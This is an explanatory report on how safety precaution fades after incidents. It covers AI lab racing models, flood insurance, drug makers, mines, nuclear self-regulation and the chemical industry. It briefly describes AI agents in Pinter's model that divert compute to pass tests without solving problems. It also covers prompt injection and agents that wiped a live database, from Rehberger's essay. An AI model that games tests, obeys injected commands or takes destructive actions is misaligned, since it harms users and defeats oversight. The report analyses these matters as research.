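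The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, and the average length was 9.56 rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Only a winner or tied player could have a setback, which made them lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum private risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

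In the two riskier groups, players do much worse if both always choose Unsafe than if both always choose Safe. Over nine rounds, they can expect about 27 points each at a maximum risk of 60% and 7 each at 90%, compared with 59 each if both always choose Safe. But a player whose rival always chooses Safe can win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, which in a nine-round race carries only a 10% risk of a setback even in the riskiest group.

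Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the early results. Players in that group were significantly less safe in simple comparisons, but not after controlling for their backgrounds and the course of the race. In the 10% group, 69% of players came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

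The rival's previous move mattered more. In one analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This effect is exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for it only after their planned comparisons had failed. It also shrank by more than half, to borderline significance, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

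The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first choice. In a simpler analysis that averaged over the players' previous moves, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

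The experiment's main limitation is that players learned whether they had suffered a setback only after the race was over. It therefore shows how people respond to rivals and to a stated risk, but not whether an incident makes them more careful or how long any such effect lasts. Two people playing for £2 are also in a very different position from a company with shareholders, staff and regulators.

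In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the game with two to five players. The effect of adding competitors depended on which model was playing. Some models could recall the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected earnings, so their choices are poor evidence of how companies would behave.

### When rivals would choose to slow down

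In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow development so safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them.

Their model has two firms. Each develops its capabilities at a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which it can change at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can happen at any time and may become more likely as the gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

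Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of permanent racing as an effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth the same to the firms as the changing rate does. The firms' behaviour depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs. The last column uses an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain | Example |
|---|---|---|
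| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not permanent racing | Above 1 |

Racing is faster than keeping pace with safety research by 1 − g, so if both firms race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard is lower than this gain, both firms are better off racing, so no promise to slow down would hold. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is between these two values, both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety research, but neither will slow down if it expects the other to keep racing.

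In the pacing outcome, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up and the leader may pause to let it do so, so the two firms do not always move at the same speed. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never waits. Faster safety research, a greater hazard and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Firms often use new models internally for months before releasing them. If a firm can hide its progress for a period L, it can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival finds out. With g at 0.5, a six-month detection delay allows a lead equal to three months of full-speed development. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing that depends on the threat of a renewed race lasts only if this delay is short enough. They suggest letting independent evaluators track the models that firms use internally.

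The firms in this model know the hazard, but real developers have to estimate it, and incidents can change their estimates. Suppose the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and an incident raises the firms' estimate from 0.4 to 0.7. Pacing becomes possible, but happens only if each firm expects the other to slow down. If the estimate jumps to 1.2, permanent racing is no longer stable. When alarm later fades and the estimate drops back to 0.7, the firms may carry on pacing, because neither has a reason to race while the other holds back. Pacing would end only when the estimate fell below 0.5, and both firms would then speed up together. Fading alarm could therefore produce a long plateau that looks like a ratchet, followed by a sudden collapse.

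Gan's model suggests that the pressure to race may be strong. A racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the monthly catastrophe rate added up over time) by at least 0.083. If the three labs decided together, a cut of 0.0025 would be enough. A racing lab requires more because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates, and because arriving earlier takes a share of the commercial prize from its rivals. But Gan assumed the speed of the race and adjusted the strength of the contest to match, so the result does not show that rivalry drives real companies. Gan also assumed a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the chance is 25%, a racing lab requires a cut of only 0.017.

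Precaution can weaken even when nobody becomes complacent. If safety research in Gan's model becomes 25% more productive, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same speed. But each month of delay now prevents less harm, so the labs speed up, raising their research share from 50% to 61%, and the probability falls only to 66%. The feedback model has the same loop, except that precaution weakens because fear fades rather than because of commercial calculation. Audits under the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 could reduce risk in Gan's model, but they would not slow the race, since the accord sets no limit on speed.

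### Risk that falls and returns without fear

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows that risk can fall after an incident and then gradually rise for a reason other than the spike and decay of precaution.

In Pinter's model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for useful work and divert the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents' objective combines the firm's profit with a score on the unauthorised task. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the more likely a shared loss is to destroy part of everyone's income.

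In a multi-period version of the model, households save a fixed share of their income to buy AI capacity for the next period. Pinter works through an example in which a loss destroys 20% of income. AI capacity is then 20% smaller in the next period, which makes useful AI work scarcer and each additional unit of it more valuable. The agents divert less as a result, and the probability of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. If no further loss occurs, saving rebuilds the capacity and the probability rises again.

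The agents in this model anticipate the probability of a loss correctly throughout, so their behavior doesn't change because they become frightened and then forget. The numbers are illustrative, and the model responds quickly because it assumes that all AI capacity wears out every period. It can still be used to separate the two explanations. In Pinter's model, a near miss that frightens people without destroying any income would leave the probability of a loss unchanged, but it would raise precaution if perceived risk were the cause.

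### Telling fear from rivalry

If perceived risk drives precaution, the timing of changes should follow incidents. If rivalry drives it, the timing should follow what other companies do.

| What to look at | Perceived risk drives precaution | Rivals drive precaution |
|---|---|---|
| What comes before a new precaution | An incident or near miss | A similar step by a rival, or an agreement |
| What comes before its removal | Months without an incident | A rival's release, or a rival relaxing its own rules |
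| Who relaxes first | The company least alarmed by the incident | Probably the company that has fallen behind |
| A second incident | Extends the precaution | Has little effect unless rivals respond |
| Better information about rivals' unreleased models | Has little effect | Makes restraint easier to sustain |

These predictions are hard to test because all the companies learn of an incident at any one of them. Several may tighten their rules in the same week because each is alarmed or because each sees the others doing it. Either explanation can also account for the end of a training pause, such as OpenAI's in 2026. The most useful cases have only one cause, such as a rival's major release during a period without incidents, or an incident at a company with no close competitor.

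Both causes can also act at once. The illustrative developer would keep its precaution for 12 months at a relative cost of 0.25. In month 8, when its perceived risk has fallen to about 0.4, a rival releases a better model. Delay now costs more sales, so the relative cost rises to 0.5. The developer drops the precaution immediately, four months early, although its perceived risk has fallen at the same rate as before. An observer who knew only the dates and assumed a constant cost would conclude that perceived risk halves every four months instead of every six.

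## Flood insurance and drug recalls: how fast precaution fades

The six-month half-life in the illustrative model was an assumption, but the rate at which precaution fades has been measured for American homeowners, because they decide every year whether to insure against floods. Ordinary home insurance excludes flood damage, so anyone who wants cover buys a separate policy under a federal programme. Parents in the vaccination scares could relax because the disease had become rare, but a homeowner who drops flood cover is in as much danger as before, so a fall in take-up must have some other cause.

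### Homeowners after a flood

Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, matched the federal programme's policy records with 643 large floods that the president declared disasters between 1990 and 2007. At least one of these floods hit 92% of the counties in the sample. Gallagher counted policies per person in each town or city and compared each flooded community with its own level in the year before the flood, after removing changes that affected the whole state. Other communities in the state thus served as an estimate of what would have happened without the flood. The comparison works if chance decides which places flood in a given year. Take-up showed no trend in the years before a flood, which fits that assumption.

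Flood insurance take-up was 8% higher in the year of the flood and 9% higher the year after. These increases are relative, so a town with 100 policies would have gone to 109. The increase then shrank steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish it from zero. The retained share was therefore close to 0 after a decade, a clear case of spike and decay. If the decline was roughly a straight line, half the increase had gone between five and six years after the flood.

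Price does not explain the pattern, since the government sets premiums nationally and does not raise them for a home that has flooded. New flood defences probably do not explain it either, because the same spike and decline followed a second flood in the same community, and the country had built most of its large flood-control projects before 1980. Homeowners also reacted about equally to low-cost and high-cost floods.

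People who saw a flood on television also bought insurance. American television markets are large. Minneapolis's stretches more than 400 miles, from the Iowa border almost to Canada. Gallagher could therefore separate the effect of living near a flood from the effect of seeing it on the news. In communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one, take-up rose by about 3%, a third of the rise in flooded places, and stayed up for six years. Distance from the flood made no difference within a market. Outside it, only communities in the very nearest counties showed much of a rise. Stations in markets that had a large flood ran over three times as many stories about large floods as stations in other markets.

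The dry communities did not respond more strongly when the flooded county's flood history most resembled their own, even though a flood there should have been better evidence of their own risk. Their precaution seems to have followed news coverage rather than what the flood implied about their own homes.

### Learning with forgetting

A jump after a flood is not necessarily irrational. Someone who uses Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, should raise their estimate of the risk whenever a flood happens. In the version that Gallagher tested, the estimated chance of a flood in any year is

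(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where S is the number of floods in t years of records. The constants α and β describe the initial belief, which works like α imaginary floods in α + β imaginary years. As the records lengthen, each new flood should matter less. Most American communities have decades of them, so one more flood should barely move the estimate.

Gallagher's alternative multiplies each past year's weight by a factor δ for every year that passes. If δ is 1, past floods keep their full weight. If δ is 0.9, a flood ten years ago counts for about a third as much as one today.

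Take two towns that have each had five floods in 50 years, with α = 1 and β = 9. One floods this year and the other doesn't, and both then stay dry. These numbers are made up to show the difference between the rules:

| Estimated yearly chance of a flood | Flooded town | Dry town | Gap now | Gap nine years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally (δ = 1) | 11.5% | 9.8% | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
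| Older years count for less (δ = 0.9) | 14.5% | 9.5% | 5.0 points | 1.9 points |

In a model where people remember all past floods, a new flood raises insurance take-up slightly and the increase hardly fades, whereas if people forget older floods, the increase is large and fades quickly. Gallagher simulated both models with the actual history of floods since 1958, and the full-memory model could not match both the size of the jump in insurance and the speed of its decline. Whenever a version of the model fitted acceptably, the best fit had δ below 1, which implies some forgetting.

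This does not establish that individual people forget, because homeowners also move and newcomers may know nothing of earlier floods. Take-up fell quickly in communities with growing populations but stayed near its peak in shrinking ones, where more of the residents would have remembered the flood. However, counties with high and low migration did not differ significantly. Departures alone also could not return take-up to its starting level, since about 5.5% of a typical county's residents are replaced each year and around 60% would still be there after nine years. But a model in which people judge flood risk only from the years they have lived in the county could match the data even if they gave older years full weight, because a few dry years outweigh one flood in a short personal record. Gallagher could not choose between the explanations because the records do not show which households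 dropped their policies.

The age of the evidence may matter too. Gallagher (2014) contrasts floods, which are spread over decades, with a cluster of cancer cases that all occurred within three years. Ordinary Bayesian updating did fit people's reactions to the cancer cases.

Letting the insurance lapse was not clearly a mistake. Premiums were 30 to 40% above the expected cost of damage for most homeowners, so some who bought in a panic may have been right to stop. Even so, Gallagher thinks discounting old floods leads people to underinsure, and Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two thirds of flood-exposed properties have no flood insurance. Contracts that last several years or renew automatically would keep take-up closer to its peak.

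### Drug makers after a serious error

Companies might be expected to remember better than households, because they have records, procedures and staff whose job is safety. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler tested this on companies that introduced drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. They built their theory from NASA's two space shuttle disasters, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003.

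Of the 146 companies in the sample, 48 had a serious error, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). The researchers looked beyond recalls, counting an error as serious if a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve a new drug, or a drug's label gained a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind. They measured attention to innovation by patent applications, and attention to safety by drug testing and scientific articles connected to new clinical trials.

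After a serious error, companies' patent applications fell significantly, while their articles on testing and trials rose. The error's effect on safety then weakened and other priorities returned, which led to later errors. Polidoro describes companies as swinging between two goals that compete for the same attention, and found no data point in the sample where a company focused equally on both.

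The measures are indirect. A company that has just lost a product may file fewer patents because it has less money. It may also run more trials because the FDA wants them before it will reconsider an application, in which case the extra safety work is partly a response to the regulator and would end once the regulator is satisfied. Eight years is also a short time for many companies to go through the full cycle twice.

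Drug factories show a similar decline without any accident to start it. In *Decay, Shock, and Renewal*, Anand, Gray and Siemsen used FDA inspection records to track how closely plants around the world followed their quality routines. Adherence tended to decline over time, though plants varied widely, and an inspection halted the decline. The decline occurred despite strict regulation, according to the Illinois News Bureau's account of the research.

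### Large failures and small ones

Coal mine data measure accidents themselves, rather than just signs of attention. In *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, Madsen analysed 938 fatal accidents at American mines between 1983 and 2006. BYU News reported the main findings. A fatal accident cut the likelihood of another at the same mine by about 85% over the next two years. The effect then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before. A minor accident cut the likelihood of a fatal one by only 7%, and that effect was gone after a year.

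A death at one mine also reduced the risk at other American mines, but only by 2.5 to 3%, about a thirtieth of the effect at the mine itself. By comparison, people in dry towns who saw a flood on television reacted a third as strongly as people in flooded towns. The effect on other mines grew after three or four years, which Madsen thinks was probably due to tighter regulation, and then tapered off.

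Space launches provide the best evidence against rapid forgetting. Madsen and Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, 426 of which failed. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held constant, knowledge from failures would have a half-life of about six years, compared with less than eight months for knowledge from successes.

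Organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 a piece of foam insulation broke off the shuttle *Atlantis* during launch. The mission succeeded and NASA barely investigated. A few months later foam broke off *Columbia* during launch, causing an accident that killed seven astronauts. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

But many such findings rely on a method with a serious problem. Researchers commonly estimate the chance of failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. Each run of successes between two failures ends, by definition, in a failure. Among launches with the same number of past failures, those with more past successes will therefore appear riskier, and past failures will appear to reduce the risk. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* demonstrates this with random data in which nobody learns. The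 usual method still found significant "learning from failure" in far more than the 5% of cases expected by chance.

The same paper lists the launch study among those using this approach but does not rerun its analysis. The 89% and 34% figures come from adding a rate of forgetting to such a model, so they deserve less weight than the flood insurance results. The researchers also applied a better method to liver transplants, looking at the next few operations after a failed one. They found no direct evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis a failure made another more likely.

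### Why organisations forget

Staff turnover is the simplest reason precaution fades. Madsen notes that 37% of mining employees leave each year. If they left at random, only 10% of the people who were at a mine when someone died would still be there five years later, about when the protective effect disappears. Madsen's data could not prove that turnover was the cause. Managers sometimes speed up turnover. In *Study shows failure better teacher than success* (2010), Desai says they may fire people, or even replace the whole workforce, when they should be studying the failure.

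Cost pressure weakens precaution among staff who stay, because safety work competes with new products for money and attention. The drug-maker study also links forgetting to investors, reorganisations and new chief executives. Each new executive takes on the cost of a precaution without having lived through the event that justified it.

Liu and Triantis turned this account into a simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. Attention to safety, A, jumps after a serious error and then erodes at a rate of A/T, where T sets how long the erosion takes. Without another error, half of it is gone after about 0.7 × T. Knowledge rises and falls with attention after a delay, so a company can still know how to be safe for a while after it has stopped paying attention. Simulated companies that put more emphasis on safety had fewer errors and so learned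 less from failure. The model synthesizes earlier research and includes no new data, so it can show that the explanation is internally consistent but not that it is true.

### Success read as proof of safety

Precaution can also erode because things go well, as in the normalisation of deviance, a term the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined. The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had data showing that seals in the booster rockets eroded and that cold made this worse. Managers repeatedly accepted the damage because earlier flights had returned safely.

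Those flights were weak evidence of safety. *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th mission. If every flight had carried a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the programme would still have had about a 62% chance of completing the first 24 without one. Each success justified slightly more confidence, but not nearly enough to set aside physical evidence of damage.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI products in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on the blog Embrace The Red. Language models do not reliably follow instructions. They are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in content such as a web page or email and the model obeys them. Even so, companies increasingly let models act on such content without a person checking. Rehberger argues that these companies confuse "the absence of a successful attack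 with the presence of robust security". He says "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline, and that competition and cost cutting speed up this drift. Willison (2025), a software developer, asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

The essay's examples include AI agents that formatted hard drives or wiped a company's live database. They show that companies sell products with known faults. But normalisation, as Vaughan described it, requires an earlier, stricter practice that people abandoned, and many of these products never had one. Some companies may also have weighed the risk and accepted it openly, since they warn customers that an agent could be compromised. Rehberger's claim fits best where a company used to require a person's approval before an agent acted and dropped the requirement after months without trouble.

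## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, chemicals after Bhopal

Two industries have adopted common standards to try to keep individual companies from forgetting accidents, as some mines and drug makers did. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American chemical manufacturers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. INPO still sends teams into every plant. Responsible Care has survived too, but during its first decade its members reduced their pollution no faster than other companies, and probably more slowly.

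### How INPO works

INPO is a private non-profit that its members fund and oversee. No law requires a company to join, but every organisation licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has always been a member. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), checks that plants obey the rules, while INPO judges them against higher standards that it writes with the industry.

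INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). A team visits each plant about every two years. The larger visits bring 18 to 25 specialists, including staff from other utilities. They watch the plant's operators handle simulated emergencies and examine areas such as maintenance, fire protection and leadership. A smaller team follows up midway between two large reviews. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and tells the utility's chief executive the score in person. Between visits, INPO analysts monitor each plant's operating data for early signs of decline.

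Chief executives must also meet to discuss the plant evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). An executive with a badly rated plant therefore has to face the heads of the other utilities. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units but was less sure about two of its coal units.

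Low scores also raise a member's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, sees INPO's evaluation reports. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive takes it up with the member's chief executive, then with its board of directors. The last step is suspension from INPO. No member had needed suspending by 2007, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), but a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance.

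INPO keeps individual evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak frankly, and members may not use what they learn to gain a commercial advantage. Members do share their operating experience, and when INPO sees the same kind of failure at several plants, it issues a report with recommendations to the whole industry.

The regulator, the NRC, acts as a backstop to INPO. If INPO learns that a utility has failed to report a violation, it must make sure the NRC finds out. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), a study of the chemical industry, notes that INPO has twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The NRC also relies on INPO's accreditation of training programmes. Membership is voluntary in law, but these ties would make leaving very difficult in practice.

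INPO's resources show little sign of decline. It had about 300 permanent staff in 2007 and 305 in 2025. Utilities lent it just over 600 people a year for short assignments in 2007 and about 650 in 2025. Its budget rose from $81.6 million to about $110 million over the same period. After inflation, that is a fall of roughly a tenth, but the number of American reactors also fell by about a tenth.

### What happened to the safety indicators

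INPO reports large improvements since its early years. A scram is an emergency shutdown of a reactor.

| Indicator | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | Above 91% | Above 93%, on a slightly different measure |
| Automatic scrams per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants | A rise in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record-low years |
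| Radiation dose to staff, and industrial accidents | High | About one seventh of the 1980s level | Steady, near record lows |

Between the early 1980s and 2007, output rose by the equivalent of about 100 days a year at full power. The American Nuclear Society's *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025) reports that no reactor was in any of the NRC's three worst performance categories.

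These indicators measure reliability and everyday accidents. The chance of another meltdown is much harder to measure because meltdowns are rare. Fewer sudden shutdowns probably mean fewer opportunities for a worse failure, but this is indirect evidence about meltdown risk.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, NEI, credits INPO, the utilities' own culture, and the NRC and its focus on the most important risks. Several struggling reactors closed for good in the 1990s, which raised the industry average. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with.

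Operators also had a financial reason to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said that recovering from even a very simple scram costs roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). At that price, six scrams a year would cost a plant $60 million, and preventing 11 scrams nationwide would save enough to cover INPO's entire annual budget. Most of the precautions INPO promotes would therefore make financial sense even without the memory of Three Mile Island.

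The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators. Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. According to King and Lenox, he thought it was helped by the small number of companies, by government regulation that limited competition between them, and by the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" that could punish anyone who did not cooperate. Rees's study describes in detail how INPO gained its influence, but it cannot show how the same plants would have performed without INPO.

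### Davis-Besse and other lapses

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had corroded a cavity through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the high-pressure cooling water. It was a near miss, and nobody was hurt. The damage had built up over years, and neither INPO's teams nor the NRC's inspectors found it when they visited the plant during that time.

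INPO concluded that a poor safety culture had contributed to the event, which it called a defining moment for the industry. It issued recommendations that every American plant carried out, and its evaluation teams checked the results. In 2003 it began sending specialists to look for leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems. In 2004 the industry published safety culture principles, which became part of the evaluation standards the following year.

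The specialist visits have continued. INPO merged them with another inspection programme in 2012 and widened them in 2016 to cover other kinds of corrosion, including in buried pipes. A near miss that harmed nobody led to a safety practice that has lasted and expanded, whereas NASA barely investigated the foam that struck *Atlantis*. But Davis-Besse also shows that peer review can miss a serious fault for years at a plant whose managers aren't looking for it.

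Another INPO programme went through the whole feedback cycle. Failures of main generators, which turn a plant's steam power into electricity, doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO started sending review teams in 2004, then suspended the visits once performance improved and moved the specialists to a more urgent problem. That may well have been the right decision, but new problems appeared, and INPO began monitoring generators again in 2016. Both times it acted on a measured trend, so it could respond to the new problems before anything dramatic happened.

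In 2021 INPO also reduced its demands on the best plants. It now scales its midpoint visits to a plant's record and expects strong performers to rely more on themselves. This puts effort where the risk is greatest, provided that a good record means low risk. The industry aims to halve serious equipment and operating failures by 2030, compared with 2021, and INPO admits that this is proving difficult. Scrams rose about two years after the change. There is no evidence that the lighter visits caused the rise. INPO and the operators responded with several corrective measures.

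Companies that did not live through Three Mile Island are now entering the industry. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said newcomers had not seen the benefits and were more likely to regard INPO as red tape. An adviser to one of the nine, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO designed for larger reactors. Most of these companies are still years from generating electricity, and some said they might join later. By April 2026, INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies.

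The NRC, at the White House's direction, is reducing its oversight of existing plants. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and has described INPO's assessments as far more intrusive than the NRC's. If Rees was right that INPO's influence depends on the regulator behind it, the NRC is using the industry's good record to justify weakening oversight that helped produce it.

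### The chemical industry's code

The Bhopal leak damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and polls showed most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded by making the Responsible Care programme a condition of membership. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, the programme dates from the mid-1980s, and the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000.

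The American version has ten principles and six codes, which together contain more than 100 management practices. The codes cover pollution, worker safety, emergency planning, transport and how customers handle products. They require a company to set goals for reducing waste, for example, but let it choose the goals. King and Lenox point out that a company could in principle meet the pollution requirement by using less paper in its offices.

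| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 22 in 2025 | About 180 |
| Standard | How well each plant actually performs | Whether the company has the required practices |
| Who checks | INPO staff and specialists from other utilities | The company itself, in a yearly report that its chief executive signs |
| Consequences for a poor performer | Criticism from other chief executives, higher premiums, possible suspension | An offer of help; expulsion was possible, but the association had not used it |

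One member of the association's board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it often limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories report their toxic chemical emissions each year. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, so they could see how members behaved before and after the programme began. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the facilities.

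A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each one by its toxicity:

E = Σ wₑ × e

Here e is the number of pounds of a chemical that a facility releases, and the sum runs over 246 chemicals. The weight, wₑ, is 1 divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company must report. Arsenic has a weight of 1 because a one-pound spill must be reported. The reporting threshold for isopropyl alcohol is 5,000 pounds, so its weight is 0.0002. A plant that releases 10 pounds of arsenic and 20,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol therefore scores 14, of which 10 comes from the arsenic.

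They then predicted each facility's score from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A facility that released more than predicted counted as dirtier than its peers, and one that became cleaner relative to its peers over a year counted as improving.

The firms that joined tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. They also polluted more than other firms of their size and type. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, a method that relies on the small number of firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

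Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by almost half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox suggest that non-members may have sped up because the programme drew public attention to them and so put them under more pressure.

Comparing Responsible Care members with non-members can mislead if the two groups would have behaved differently anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this with data on 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a firm joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant in question. They give the example of Dow Chemical, which might face local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible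 Care then costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. Dow's Louisiana plant is therefore more likely to belong to the programme, but the pressure in New Jersey does not itself make the Louisiana plant cleaner. The method fails if firms transfer cleaner technology between plants, and they used statistical tests to look for such problems.

The programme caused members' plants to release 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by 4% a year, so the difference equals about three and a half years of reductions.

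The exact size of the effect is uncertain. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a somewhat smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no difference on average, though members produced 7 to 9% more air pollution in some versions of the analysis. A small group of plants had become cleaner because of the programme, while a much larger group had become dirtier. None of the three analyses found that the programme reduced pollution overall.

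The people killed in Bhopal died from a gas leak, however, not from routine emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents at American chemical plants that killed at least one person or put three in hospital, and their results were more favourable to the programme. This may be because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The programme's advice may have been enough where companies already wanted to improve.

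### Free-riding and outside certification

Responsible Care protected a shared reputation, so each company could free-ride on the others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes free-riding from two other problems. Adverse selection means that the worst performers have the most to gain from joining, because membership makes them look like everyone else. Moral hazard means that companies make less effort after joining because they face less pressure.

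King and Lenox compare the result to a smoke screen. If each company had responded to public anger in its own way, outsiders could have told the serious ones from the rest, but the common code made them all look alike. After an accident, a member could also point to the code as evidence that it had not been negligent.

Vaccination coverage falls when parents see no disease. In the chemical industry, precaution could weaken even though the danger remained visible in a federal database, because the programme itself may have eased public pressure while pollution continued. Researchers had to compare the companies to show the difference.

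By October 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders had to verify, according to an industry statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that in 2005, 21 years after Bhopal, the association made independent certification compulsory for all members.

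King's research may have contributed to this. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in improving the programme. King also argues that successful schemes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and usually have third parties check the members. If this account is right, published evidence of poor performance triggered the change, without another disaster like Bhopal.

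### How airlines collect reports of mistakes

Fading memories are less of a problem for airlines, because their voluntary programmes address mistakes before they cause a crash. Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, a pilot who makes a mistake can report it to a committee with members from the airline, the pilots' union and the Federal Aviation Administration. The committee looks for ways to prevent a repeat and usually recommends no punishment, unless the act was deliberate or involved drugs, alcohol or a crime. Pilots therefore have a reason to report errors that nobody else would have noticed.

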